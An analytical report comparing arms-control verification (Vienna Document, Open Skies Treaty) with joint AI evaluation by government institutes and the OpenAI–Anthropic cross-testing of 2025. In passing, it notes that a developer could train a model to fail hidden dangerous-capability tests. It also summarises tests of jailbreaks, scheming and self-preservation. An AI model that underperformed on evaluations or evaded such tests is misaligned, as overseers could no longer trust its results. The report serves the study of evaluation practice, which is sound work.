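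The test is less fair to the Vienna Document, which can correct a misunderstanding but cannot stop a government that has decided to attack. Ukraine was right about why the Russian troops were there, so an honest answer from Russia would only have confirmed Ukraine's view.

The regimes arguably gave some warning of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but it was weak. A state holding a harmless exercise can usually explain it, so Russia's refusal to do so was evidence that something was wrong. But Russia had also been uncooperative in April 2021, and no invasion followed that spring. Satellite images and American intelligence had also already drawn attention to the build-up without help from the OSCE.

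As an OSCE member, France saw the same requests and refusals as every other member. The head of its armed forces, Thierry Burkhard, said after the invasion that French intelligence had expected Russia to choose other options because of the enormous cost of conquering Ukraine. The refusals had evidently not been enough to change that assessment.

The pandemic made a refused inspection an even weaker warning sign. Many states had stopped accepting inspectors since 2020 because of it, so when Russia gave the same reason in January 2022, its refusal looked much like many others. If the rest of Europe had resumed inspections by then, Russia's refusal would have stood out more and been harder to explain away.

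## The Open Skies Treaty: shared images at a limited resolution

The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph it with cameras that every member has had the chance to approve. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the idea in 1955, but the Soviet Union rejected it as espionage. President George H. W. Bush revived it in 1989, and 24 states signed the treaty in March 1992. It took effect in 2002 and had 34 members at its peak, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021).

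Open Skies covered all of Russia, while the CFE Treaty stopped at the Urals. Open Skies also covered the United States and Canada, which the other European agreements left out.

Each member has a quota of flights it must accept every year, and it may not make more than it accepts. The United States had a quota of 42, as did Russia and Belarus together. Germany, Britain and Ukraine had 12 each, and Portugal had two.

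### One mission, from notice to negative

The *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) requires a member to give another at least 72 hours' notice before its observation aircraft arrives, and to notify all other members at the same time. When Russia was still a member, for example, Norway could give it notice at nine on a Monday morning, and the aircraft could arrive at nine on Thursday.

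Russian officials first checked that the cameras were still covered. The crew could remove the covers only from outside the aircraft, so they could not have taken pictures on the way in. Russia could then inspect the aircraft and its sensors. If it distrusted the Norwegian aircraft, it could insist on supplying its own, with sensors as good as the treaty allowed.

If Norway handed over its route at noon on Thursday, Russia had until four o'clock to accept it or propose changes. Russia could request changes for weather or flight safety, but it could not keep the aircraft away from any part of the country. The flight could start at noon on Friday at the earliest and had to finish by nine on Monday. Russia had about four days' warning of the flight but only one day's warning of the route. In that time it could suspend a sensitive exercise or move a secret vehicle into a shed, but it could not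 hide a new airfield.

Two Russian monitors, an interpreter, and one additional monitor for each sensor control station flew with the Norwegian crew. The aircraft could not circle over one spot or transmit any images. After landing, the two sides sealed the film together. If Norway developed it, two Russian officials could watch every step.

Norway kept the original negative, and Russia received a copy made directly from it. If the aircraft carried duplicate cameras, Russia chose which of the two negatives to take, so Norway could not simply keep the better one. Within a week of leaving, Norway sent all members a report of the route and when each sensor was running. Any member could then order copies of the images.

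### What the sensors could show

The treaty defines ground resolution as the smallest distance between two objects at which they still appear separate, and sets a limit on it for each kind of sensor. The last column of the table compares each limit with the length of a tank hull, about seven metres.

| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | Main use | Resolution intervals along the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
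| Photographic camera | 30 cm | Still pictures by day | 23 |
| Video camera | 30 cm | Moving pictures by day | 23 |
| Infrared scanner | 50 cm | Heat, by day or night | 14 |
| Radar | 3 m | Large objects, at night or through cloud | 2 |

At a resolution of 30 centimetres, an observer can count the tanks in a vehicle park and distinguish them from trucks. Roads, railways, airports and factories are also easy to see. The Congressional Research Service says that the limits prevented observers from recognising sensitive details, such as those of electronic equipment. Radar at three metres might reveal that a field was full of vehicles, but not what kind they were.

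Members used fewer types of sensor than the treaty allowed. Graef notes in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* that only the photographic and video cameras were in use in 2021. The flights therefore depended on daylight and reasonably clear weather.

A camera takes finer pictures from lower down, so a limit on resolution also requires a minimum height. With the same lens and film, halving the height roughly halves the smallest gap a picture can show. A camera that resolves 30 centimetres from 2,000 metres would resolve about 15 centimetres from 1,000 metres, so the crew may not use it below 2,000 metres. If bad weather forces the aircraft lower, the host can have the camera switched off.

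### A jointly approved instrument

Members of the Open Skies Treaty agreed in advance how much detail a picture could show. The same 30-centimetre resolution limit applied everywhere, so a host could not blur the images of one sensitive base. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, by contrast, a government can leave more out of its reports when it has more to hide.

Every member could also take part in certifying each type of aircraft and its sensors, and no state could use a type until it had passed. The sensors had to be commercially available to all members. The host laid out a calibration target near the airfield, which the crew could photograph to confirm the camera's resolution. A member that later suspected a sensor differed from the certified one could demand a demonstration flight.

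Equal access to the images mattered most to states without satellites. George Shultz, a former American secretary of state, called the flights those states' "only means of alleviating security concerns through timely overhead imagery". A small country could order copies of pictures the United States had taken. The host country also benefited, because it could see from its own copy exactly what the visitors had learned.

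For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a dangerous-capability evaluation that both sides approve in advance and that reports only a coarse result, such as a broad score band. But unlike a camera, a test becomes less useful once the tested side has seen it. Russian officials could examine a Norwegian lens, and their tanks would still look the same from the air. A developer that examines the 200 tasks in the hypothetical evaluation can train its model to solve them, or to fail them. The two sides could approve sample tasks and keep the real ones hidden, but then the tested side would have to trust a test it had not inspected.

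### How states used the flights

Members had made 1,500 flights by October 2019. Russia's foreign ministry later put the total at 1,580, according to the Lokmat Times' *Russia officially withdraws from Open Skies Treaty* (2021). The ministry counted 646 flights by Russia and 449 over Russia. The United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States, so most Russian flights must have gone over Europe and Canada.

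States could also invite extra flights in a crisis. Ukraine did so in 2014, and the flights helped monitor activity along its border with Russia. Armed men kept OSCE observers out of Crimea that year. Aircraft do not have to pass checkpoints, although they do need safe airspace. The images gave other governments a record of activity near the border, but they could not make Russia change its behavior.

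### Disputes over Georgia and Kaliningrad

The treaty bars flights within ten kilometres of the border of any neighbouring state that is not a member. After its war with Georgia in 2008, Russia recognised the Georgian regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states. From 2010 it used the rule to ban flights near its border with them (Davis, *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*). Georgia, the United States and others regarded both regions as part of Georgia, a member, so in their view the rule did not apply.

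The strip of land was narrow, but accepting the ban could have looked like accepting Russia's claim about the two regions. In 2012 Georgia responded by closing its airspace to Russian flights. The quarrel later affected every member, because members divided up the quotas by consensus. They could not agree on quotas for 2018, so no regular flights took place that year.

Kaliningrad is a heavily armed Russian region between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 Russia limited Open Skies flights there to 500 kilometres, saying that a Polish flight had endangered civil aircraft. Other members replied that the treaty did not permit this limit and that it reduced their view of an important area. Kaliningrad is about 200 kilometres from east to west, so a crew could still cross it twice in one flight but could no longer cover it as thoroughly.

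The United States retaliated in 2017 by limiting Russian flights over Hawaii and ending overnight stays at two air bases. Russia then reduced the number of airfields American crews could use. In 2019 Russia refused a joint American and Canadian flight over a large military exercise, citing flight safety and saying the Americans had turned down another time. A later flight might have been useless because the exercise could have ended by then.

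Russia showed signs of compromise in February 2020, when it allowed Estonia, Lithuania and the United States to fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad. Davis suggests that Russia may have wanted to influence the American debate about leaving the treaty.

### The objection to digital cameras

The treaty originally required black-and-white film, but members later began switching to digital cameras. Some American military and intelligence officials warned that better optical technology could help Russia make up for weaknesses in its satellites. Others replied that Russia would use commercially available cameras that stayed within the treaty's limits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that commercial satellites offered images at a resolution of 25 centimetres, slightly finer than the 30 centimetres the treaty allows.

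The reply is persuasive about detail, because a digital camera certified at 30 centimetres shows no smaller objects than film does at the same resolution. It does not fully address how the images can be used, since digital images are quicker to copy and easier to search by computer. The treaty's resolution limit applies to each image and does not restrict what an intelligence service can learn by combining thousands of them.

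American officials also objected to what Russia photographed. William Evanina, then head of American counterintelligence, said that Russia had used the flights to collect intelligence on civilian infrastructure, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI leaders comment on Open Skies treaty*. But the treaty allowed every member to photograph civilian sites, so this was not a violation. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, alleged that Russia appeared to use the images to plan missile strikes on infrastructure. When reporters asked for evidence, an American official said he was not at liberty to give details, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty*. The treaty restricts the images to its own purposes, but it has no means of checking how members use them.

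### The two withdrawals

Pompeo announced on 21 May 2020 that the United States would leave the treaty. His main reason was Russia's restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad, near Georgia and over the 2019 exercise. He also accused Russia of using the treaty to advance its territorial claims, since Russia had named an airfield in occupied Crimea as a refuelling stop. Russia denied any violation and called the disputes technical.

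Twelve European governments shared the American concerns about Russia but regretted the decision to withdraw from a treaty they called "functioning and useful", according to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020). Their position seems stronger if the aim was to see Russian forces. Russia had restricted some flights, but leaving ended all American flights over Russia, while Russia could still photograph American bases in Europe.

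The American withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020. As a candidate, Joe Biden had criticised the withdrawal, but his administration told Russia in May 2021 that the United States would not return. It argued that rejoining while Russia was violating the treaty would send the wrong message.

Russia meanwhile set two conditions for staying. The remaining members had to promise in writing to allow flights over American bases on their territory, and not to pass images of Russia to the United States. The second demand addressed a real free-riding problem, because American officials could have seen Russia through their allies' images without opening their own country to Russian aircraft. But Russia made agreement unlikely when, on 22 December 2020, it bypassed the treaty's commission and gave the other members until 1 January to accept. Sixteen European states refused but offered to keep talking.

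In January 2021 Russia said that the American exit had "destroyed the balance of interests" behind the treaty, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia May Leave Open Skies Treaty* (2021) reports. Russia's withdrawal took effect on 18 December 2021, just under ten weeks before it invaded Ukraine. By then, strict quarantine rules for foreign crews had already made flights over Russia nearly impossible.

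### Whether satellites made the treaty redundant

Even in 1992, most analysts agreed that the United States would learn little from the flights that its satellites did not already show. Other countries could later buy similar pictures from commercial satellite operators, without giving the observed country three days' notice or risking a refused flight.

Satellites follow fixed orbits and cloud can block their cameras, while an aircraft's crew can choose a route and wait a day for better weather. Davis adds that most members had little or no access to satellites, so the flights gave them an independent source of images. That argument has weakened as commercial images have become easier to buy.

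A better defence of the treaty is that governments can use its images openly in a dispute. A government that publishes a spy satellite image reveals how good the satellite is, and the accused state can call the image a fake. With an Open Skies image, the accused state will have had monitors on the aircraft, signed the flight report and received the same image. The two governments can therefore skip the argument over whether the image is real and discuss what the vehicles in it are for.

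This advantage is large over secret images but smaller over commercial ones, which governments can also show openly. The other side does not sign commercial images, but several companies may have photographed the same place, which makes it hard to allege forgery. Open Skies also depended on the host's cooperation, which Russia withheld for flights over the 2019 exercise, when outsiders most wanted to look. Satellites have replaced most of what the treaty offered for early warning, but they have not replaced the shared record or the regular contact between officers, which the US Congress listed among the losses when it asked how the government would make up for leaving.

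### The treaty today

The treaty remains in force among 32 states, including Belarus and Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. Russia's foreign ministry estimated that the treaty would cover about 80 per cent less area without Russia and the United States, according to TASS's *Zone of Treaty on Open Skies will decline by 80%* (2021).

The remaining members have few places they badly want to observe. NATO countries do not fly over one another, and almost a third of all flights, including more than half of Canada's, used to go over Russia and Belarus. Graef expected interest to shift to Belarus, Ukraine and perhaps Georgia and Bosnia and Herzegovina, but at the end of 2021 the members had still not agreed on quotas for the next year. Belarus had no aircraft of its own and had relied on Russia's. Germany had meanwhile used its new Open Skies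 aircraft to photograph the July 2021 floods for relief workers.

In November 2026 European diplomats told the Financial Times they were ready to discuss reviving Open Skies with Russia, as Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026) reports. European willingness may not be enough, because the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the Russian Federation* (2021) named American participation as a major reason Russia had joined, and the United States has retired both of its observation aircraft.

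## The network of national AI institutes: joint testing among partners

Members of the Open Skies Treaty approved a camera together before they compared its pictures. Ten governments are now trying to do something similar for tests of AI models, through a network of public institutes they launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China had not joined by July 2026.

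The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) gave the network the aims of helping governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggesting ways to reduce the harm. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name, calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The network now talks less about preventing harm and more about giving businesses and governments the confidence to adopt AI.

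Britain coordinates the network in 2026. Members met in Seoul that July and finished their first joint guidance on testing, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They plan to work next on AI agents, models that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. Sharing is voluntary. Members promised to exchange research and evaluation results only "as appropriate" (Thurnherr, *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, 2025).

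### One model, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024. They chose Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone can run it. They used harmless public tests, such as school maths problems and questions about a written passage, some of which had no answer.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores:

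| Institute | Maths (%) | Reading (score out of 100) | How it prompted the model in the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2, after an initial 89.9 | 77.5 | Basic instructions and four worked examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

Singapore's first maths score was more than six points below the American one, although both institutes had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The three teams swapped code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and that their software extracted the final answer in different ways. If a model runs out of space before it finishes its reasoning, or writes the answer in a form the software doesn't recognise, a problem it could solve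 counts as a failure. Once the teams had fixed these differences, the scores nearly agreed.

The gap in the reading test arose because the American team had spent extra time improving its prompts. Its score shows what the model can do with that help, while the British score shows what it does with basic instructions. If the institutes had exchanged threshold reports with the level set at 80, the Americans would have answered "above" and the other two "below", and all three answers would have been truthful.

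### The same answers, graded twice

The second exercise, which the network reported in February 2025, tested whether models behave as safely in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated more than 6,000 prompts for tests in ten languages, from French to Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

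Singapore's institute ran the tests on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan the Japanese ones on their own systems. A third model graded the answers, and people from the institutes then graded them again. By the human grades, the two models gave acceptable answers 85 and 74 per cent of the time on average. They were usually a little safer in English, and were weakest against prompts meant to trick them.

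The grading model disagreed with people about 19 per cent of the time in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. In the Japanese institute's figures for one set of 400 answers from a single model, the grading model accepted 359 and the human graders 319. The grading model counted 67 refusals and the humans 152. Two institutes with identical transcripts could therefore report that the tested model behaved acceptably 90 per cent of the time or 80 per cent, depending on whether a model or people did the grading. The real gap may be wider, because the human graders could see the grading model's verdicts, which may have influenced their own.

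The grading model made mistakes most often when an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. Human graders also disagreed with each other. When shown similar answers about disabling copyright protection, a French grader thought they had enough detail to act on, but an English-language grader did not.

Translation sometimes changed the test. A request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it in Malay, which sounds innocent. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, and the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems had expired in Canada, so a prompt meant to test piracy no longer asked for anything illegal.

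The exercise also covered cyber security. AISI ran a public set of hacking tasks and an internal French one on Mistral Large, while Japan and South Korea supplied translations. This time the members agreed on the prompts beforehand, which saved a lot of work afterwards, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). But because one institute ran the main tests, the members gave up the kind of cross-check that had exposed Singapore's low maths score.

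### Tests of agents

The network published its third exercise in July 2025, when it met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States had helped lead the first exercise and contributed to the second, but it did not take part in the third. It has not left the network, though, and NIST, the American standards agency, promotes the network's later work in a notice titled *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

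One strand, led by Singapore, tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. On average, one model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks and the other in 23 per cent. These rates are much lower than those in the second exercise, but the models and tasks also differed.

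Two other models acted as graders, and their grades differed from people's even more often than the grading model's had in the second exercise. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports an average disagreement of about 23 per cent for one and 28 per cent for the other. In some cases, an agent started a malicious task and then stopped to ask for more details. People failed it for starting, while some of the grading models passed it because it had not finished.

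In the cyber strand, AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia's institute started from the same set-up and then changed one setting at a time. Most changes mattered less than the institutes had expected. New prompts made no significant difference, and neither did doubling the amount of text a model could process on each task. This result may not hold for stronger models. The two models tested solved only about a tenth of the harder tasks, so a larger text allowance was of little use to them.

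How testers count repeated attempts matters far more. One model made ten attempts at each of 79 tasks, and on 45 of those tasks it had both successes and failures. An institute that counts a task as solved after any success would therefore give this model a score 57 percentage points higher than one that requires all ten attempts to succeed.

Faults in the test can also lower a score. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. The report also contains an error that would matter in an official exchange. Its analysis identifies Model E as the one that lost accuracy when the testers made its output more random, but its key findings name Model F.

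### What must match before scores can be compared

The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guidance that members finished in July, says that grading should always use the same criteria and the same graders. Prompts and settings need to match only if the aim is to compare models under equal conditions. If the aim is to find out the most a model can do, each model may need its own prompts, because a prompt that suits one model can lower another's performance.

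For a dangerous-capability evaluation, then, two institutes should not simply copy each other's prompts. They need to try about equally hard, which is more difficult to check, and to record what they did. The guidance asks testers to keep a record of:

- the exact version of the model and the company running it, since some providers run a compressed or otherwise weaker copy
- whether the model's safeguards were switched on
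- the prompts, the limits on output and the amount of reasoning allowed
- the number of attempts and the rule for combining them
- the version of the test code, along with the full logs

Testers should also refine their prompts on one set of tasks and report the score on another. In the hypothetical 200-task evaluation, they might practice on 150 tasks and report the score on only the remaining 50. If they use the same tasks for both, the score partly reflects how well they have fitted their prompts to those particular tasks.

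Some differences in scores are just chance. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On a fresh set of similar questions, its score could plausibly fall between 74 and 89, so a rival's model that scores 87 is not clearly better.

The guidance has its largest gaps in the tests that matter most for an exchange of dangerous-capability results. It mainly covers tests with automatic grading. It says that many of its practices also apply to agents, but leaves the special problems of testing agents to other documents. It does not cover attempts to break safeguards or studies of how much a model helps a human user. The most worrying cyber and biological results often come from these kinds of tests.

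### What the institutes publish, share and withhold

The network publishes a great deal about its methods. The prompts from the language tests are online, and so are the two software packages that members use to run evaluations, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. But the network has become less open about individual models' results. In the first exercise, it named Llama and published its scores. In the second, it named both models but did not reveal which scores belonged to which, and in the third it did not name the models.

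Partners share more with each other than with the public. In the first exercise they exchanged code and transcripts, and in the second France let AISI use its internal hacking tasks. The Canadian institute suggests that evaluators could also use secure channels to send other institutes in the network methods for defeating a model's safeguards, and give the public only a general description. Test questions about weapons should go only to vetted recipients who need them. Members have not fully settled what to share, which AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed as an open question in February 2026.

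The developer may need the most detail, including the exact weaknesses that testers found, so that it can fix them. It also has the most to lose from a leak if the model is unreleased. In autumn 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October. In November they published their findings on biology, cyber security, software development and the model's safeguards. By waiting until after the release, the institutes could inform the public without giving Anthropic's competitors early information about the model.

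### The risk of losing companies' trust

Thurnherr sees three benefits for Britain and the United States in sharing with the network. If institutes agree on methods, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. Openness may persuade other governments that the two countries with the best access are using it responsibly. And more institutes can help with the work if they don't have to start from scratch.

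The main risk is that companies stop cooperating, since many institutes depend on voluntary access to models. If an institute passes on a trade secret, or a partner leaks it, the company may share less next time. An institute without legal powers may then not know what to ask for. Leaked results could also show a hostile state or a criminal group which abilities are worth pursuing.

Thurnherr therefore asks whether a piece of information is a company's property, and whether a leak could advance dangerous abilities or harm national security. The answers give three levels of caution, which the table lists alongside what members have done.

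| Advice | Examples | What members have done |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Testing standards, software, definitions of an AI incident | Published joint guidance and used common software |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, results after a model's release, forecasts of future abilities | Swapped code and transcripts for an open-weight model; France supplied hacking tasks |
| Keep from the full network, but perhaps share with a close ally | Results before release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Britain and the United States tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet together |

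The most visible gain from joint testing is added capacity. Kenya wrote fraud tasks for the third exercise, and Canada graded answers in Farsi and Telugu, which few institutes could have done. Singapore and South Korea have since jointly tested agents for data leaks, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026*. Members have been slower to agree, and in early 2026 they could not even settle how flexible a report template should be.

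Companies still seem to trust the institutes. AISI's 2026 report on how AI systems are becoming harder to monitor includes a test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, and the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* mentions a new agreement between the Canadian institute and Cohere, a Canadian AI company. But this is weak evidence that sharing is safe, because all but one of the models in the network's main tests were open-weight, so their developers had little left to protect. Nobody knows how a company would react if its unreleased model's results went to all ten members.

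Thurnherr also warns that institutes that share everything may all end up using the same methods and making the same mistakes. The first exercise supports this. Singapore found its error because two other teams had tested the same model with their own methods. If all three had used the same faulty code, they would have agreed on the wrong score.

### Whether this would work between rivals

The optimistic view is that rivals can reuse the network's methods without being partners. China doesn't need to join the network to read its guidance or run its software. Outsiders already use the results. For example, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, draws on the network's second joint testing exercise.

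Open-weight models make joint testing between rivals more practical. American and Chinese testers could each run the same public tests on the same published model and compare scores, much as an Open Skies crew photographed a calibration target to check its camera. If the scores differed, the two sides could look for the cause without revealing anything about their secret models. American testers already examine Chinese open-weight models without needing China's permission.

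Sceptics reply that the network works because its members already trust one another. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States have shared intelligence for decades, and most of the others are American allies. Singapore is a partial exception, since it has led much of the testing though it has no mutual defence treaty with the United States. Its role suggests that countries can cooperate on public tests without a formal alliance, but offers little evidence about secret tests, which even close partners have mostly kept out of the network.

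The sceptics are right that these exercises did not test honesty between rivals. No member had much to gain by cheating, and the errors that came to light look like honest ones. A rival could match the other side's score on Llama and then make a half-hearted effort with its own best model. The two sides would also find it hard to investigate a suspicious result. The institutes explained Singapore's low maths score by sharing their code and transcripts, which are the records a rival would be least willing to show for a secret model.

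## OpenAI and Anthropic: findings shared between rival companies

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, unlike the government institutes in the testing network, which are partners. The two companies have still shared safety findings, in two quite different ways. In the summer of 2025, each tested the other's released models and published the results. In their joint statement of December 2026, they disclosed weaknesses in internet cryptography but kept almost all other details of the findings secret.

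### Testing each other's models in 2025

Each company ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI used Anthropic's public API, which is open to any paying developer (OpenAI, 2025). Both companies also relaxed some of the external safeguards around their models that would have interfered with the tests, an arrangement unavailable to ordinary customers.

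OpenAI and Anthropic mostly evaluated the alignment of each other's models. OpenAI tested whether Anthropic's models obeyed the right instructions, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules), invented facts or schemed. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery of the user, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse and behaviour that could undermine oversight, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Neither company learned much about the dangerous capabilities of the other's models, which probably made the exercise easier to agree to.

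OpenAI's main results were as follows.

| Test | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Password protection | Keep a password secret despite tricks | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had a perfect score |
| Conflicting instructions | Keep to the operator's rules when a user pushes against them | Both Claude models did slightly better than o3 |
| Jailbreaks | Refuse 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations | Claude scored a little below o3 and o4-mini, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker |
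| Factual questions | Answer without inventing facts or browsing the web | Claude refused up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less but invented more |
| Scheming | Avoid deceptive behaviour in staged situations | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

Anthropic found that o3 was better aligned than its own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. No model appeared seriously misaligned.

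These reports are fairly believable because each company published some results that favoured its competitor. But the results did less damage to OpenAI than they might have, because it had launched GPT-5 a few weeks before publishing them and used the same post to describe how the new model had improved on several of the weaknesses Anthropic found.

### Why the scores needed transcripts

The jailbreak scores alone would have misled readers. OpenAI used a model to grade the answers, and its staff then read a large selection of the apparent failures. They concluded that grading errors caused most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's two reasoning models.

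In one test, a landlord who despised babies, old people and people with disabilities asked for a professional way to keep them out. Sonnet 4 refused outright, and the grader passed it. Opus 4 listed lawful ways to choose tenants, such as credit checks, and explained the duty to treat all applicants equally, but the grader failed it. Grading errors like this affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models, so a company's automatic grader may penalise a rival's model for refusing in an unfamiliar style.

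Other features of the tests may have helped Claude. OpenAI designed the conflicting-instructions test to probe its own models, and human testers developed the prompts by working against particular models. OpenAI then gave Claude the same prompts word for word. A trick that works on GPT-4o may fail on Claude even if Claude has a similar weakness elsewhere. Claude also resisted some jailbreaks in less common languages, apparently because it did not understand them, and a later model with better language skills might comply.

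OpenAI did not aim for exact comparisons, since each company knew its own models much better than the other's. It also left out one group of tests because the two companies structure their instructions differently. It found the exercise straightforward to run, but thought more standardized testing software would make the next one easier. It also thought public bodies such as AISI could help.

A tester using an API can see a model's answers and sometimes its written reasoning, but not how the developer trained it. With this access, neither company could tell whether the other was developing a stronger model, or confirm exactly how far the other had relaxed its safeguards. Readers had to trust that both companies had published the results that mattered.

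### The agreement that nearly followed

In 2026 the companies came close to a more formal arrangement. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed the talks, and *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, relayed the terms. Under a legally binding agreement, each company would have tested the other's models for flaws and dangers. Each would have had API access to models already on sale but not to unreleased ones, and both promised not to keep the other's data.

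The talks got as far as drafting contracts. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes coverage saying that the companies then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Neither company appears to have explained why. Elon Musk has since proposed something similar, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, praised the idea.

Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests that trade secrets were an obstacle. A tester learns a rival model's strengths and weaknesses, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. This explanation is plausible in general but weaker for this deal, which covered only models that any customer could already query. The companies had also accepted much the same risk in 2025.

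Legal liability may fit better. If a rival warns a company in writing about a danger and the company releases the model anyway, anyone harmed can cite the warning in court. Musk said the liability in such a case "would be enormous". The 2025 exercise was a single pilot on models already public, whereas a standing contract could have produced such warnings regularly. A company that stayed out would avoid this written record, so Ehsan thinks only a rule that binds every developer would be stable. He also warns that two dominant companies could certify each other and put smaller competitors at a disadvantage without making anyone safer.

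### The Frontier Model Forum and competition law

The Frontier Model Forum had already announced in March 2025 that all its members, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. On paper this agreement is broader than the abandoned deal, because a member can warn the others about a capability as well as a flaw. But members share the information privately, as Wassenaar's members do with refusal notices, so outsiders cannot tell how often or in how much detail they warn one another. Companies outside the Forum have no right to the warnings, and no Chinese developer was a member when the agreement was signed.

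Competition law also limits what companies can tell one another. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under that section, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. They want triple damages and a court order, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

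The suit concerns an alleged slowdown, not an exchange of test results, but it may still make companies cautious about exchanges because the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Sam Altman of OpenAI then said his company would not wait for one. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without it as evidence of intent, so a company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to request a waiver.

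An exchange of evaluation results could raise the same problem. Suppose one company tells another that its unreleased model is above a dangerous level and that it will hold the model back for three months. The second company, no longer afraid of losing customers, delays its own model too. A customer's lawyer might call this an agreement to delay a product, even if safety staff might call it prudent. Publishing findings on models already on sale, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, carries less legal risk but gives the least warning.

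Amodei also wrote that it would help to have a government mediate. In December 2026 a government acted as an intermediary between the two companies, but its involvement did not give them a waiver.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

The public learned of the discovery through separate announcements that seemed to conflict. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. On Wednesday, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks and protects codes, urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to switch to the post-quantum standards faster. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use (Hale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

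Many readers could not tell whether the NSA meant Monday's attack or something else. The NSA also appeared to contradict itself. It called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026), but said in a statement with two other agencies the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true if an attack is serious but slow, expensive or hard to carry out, though the agencies did not explain this.

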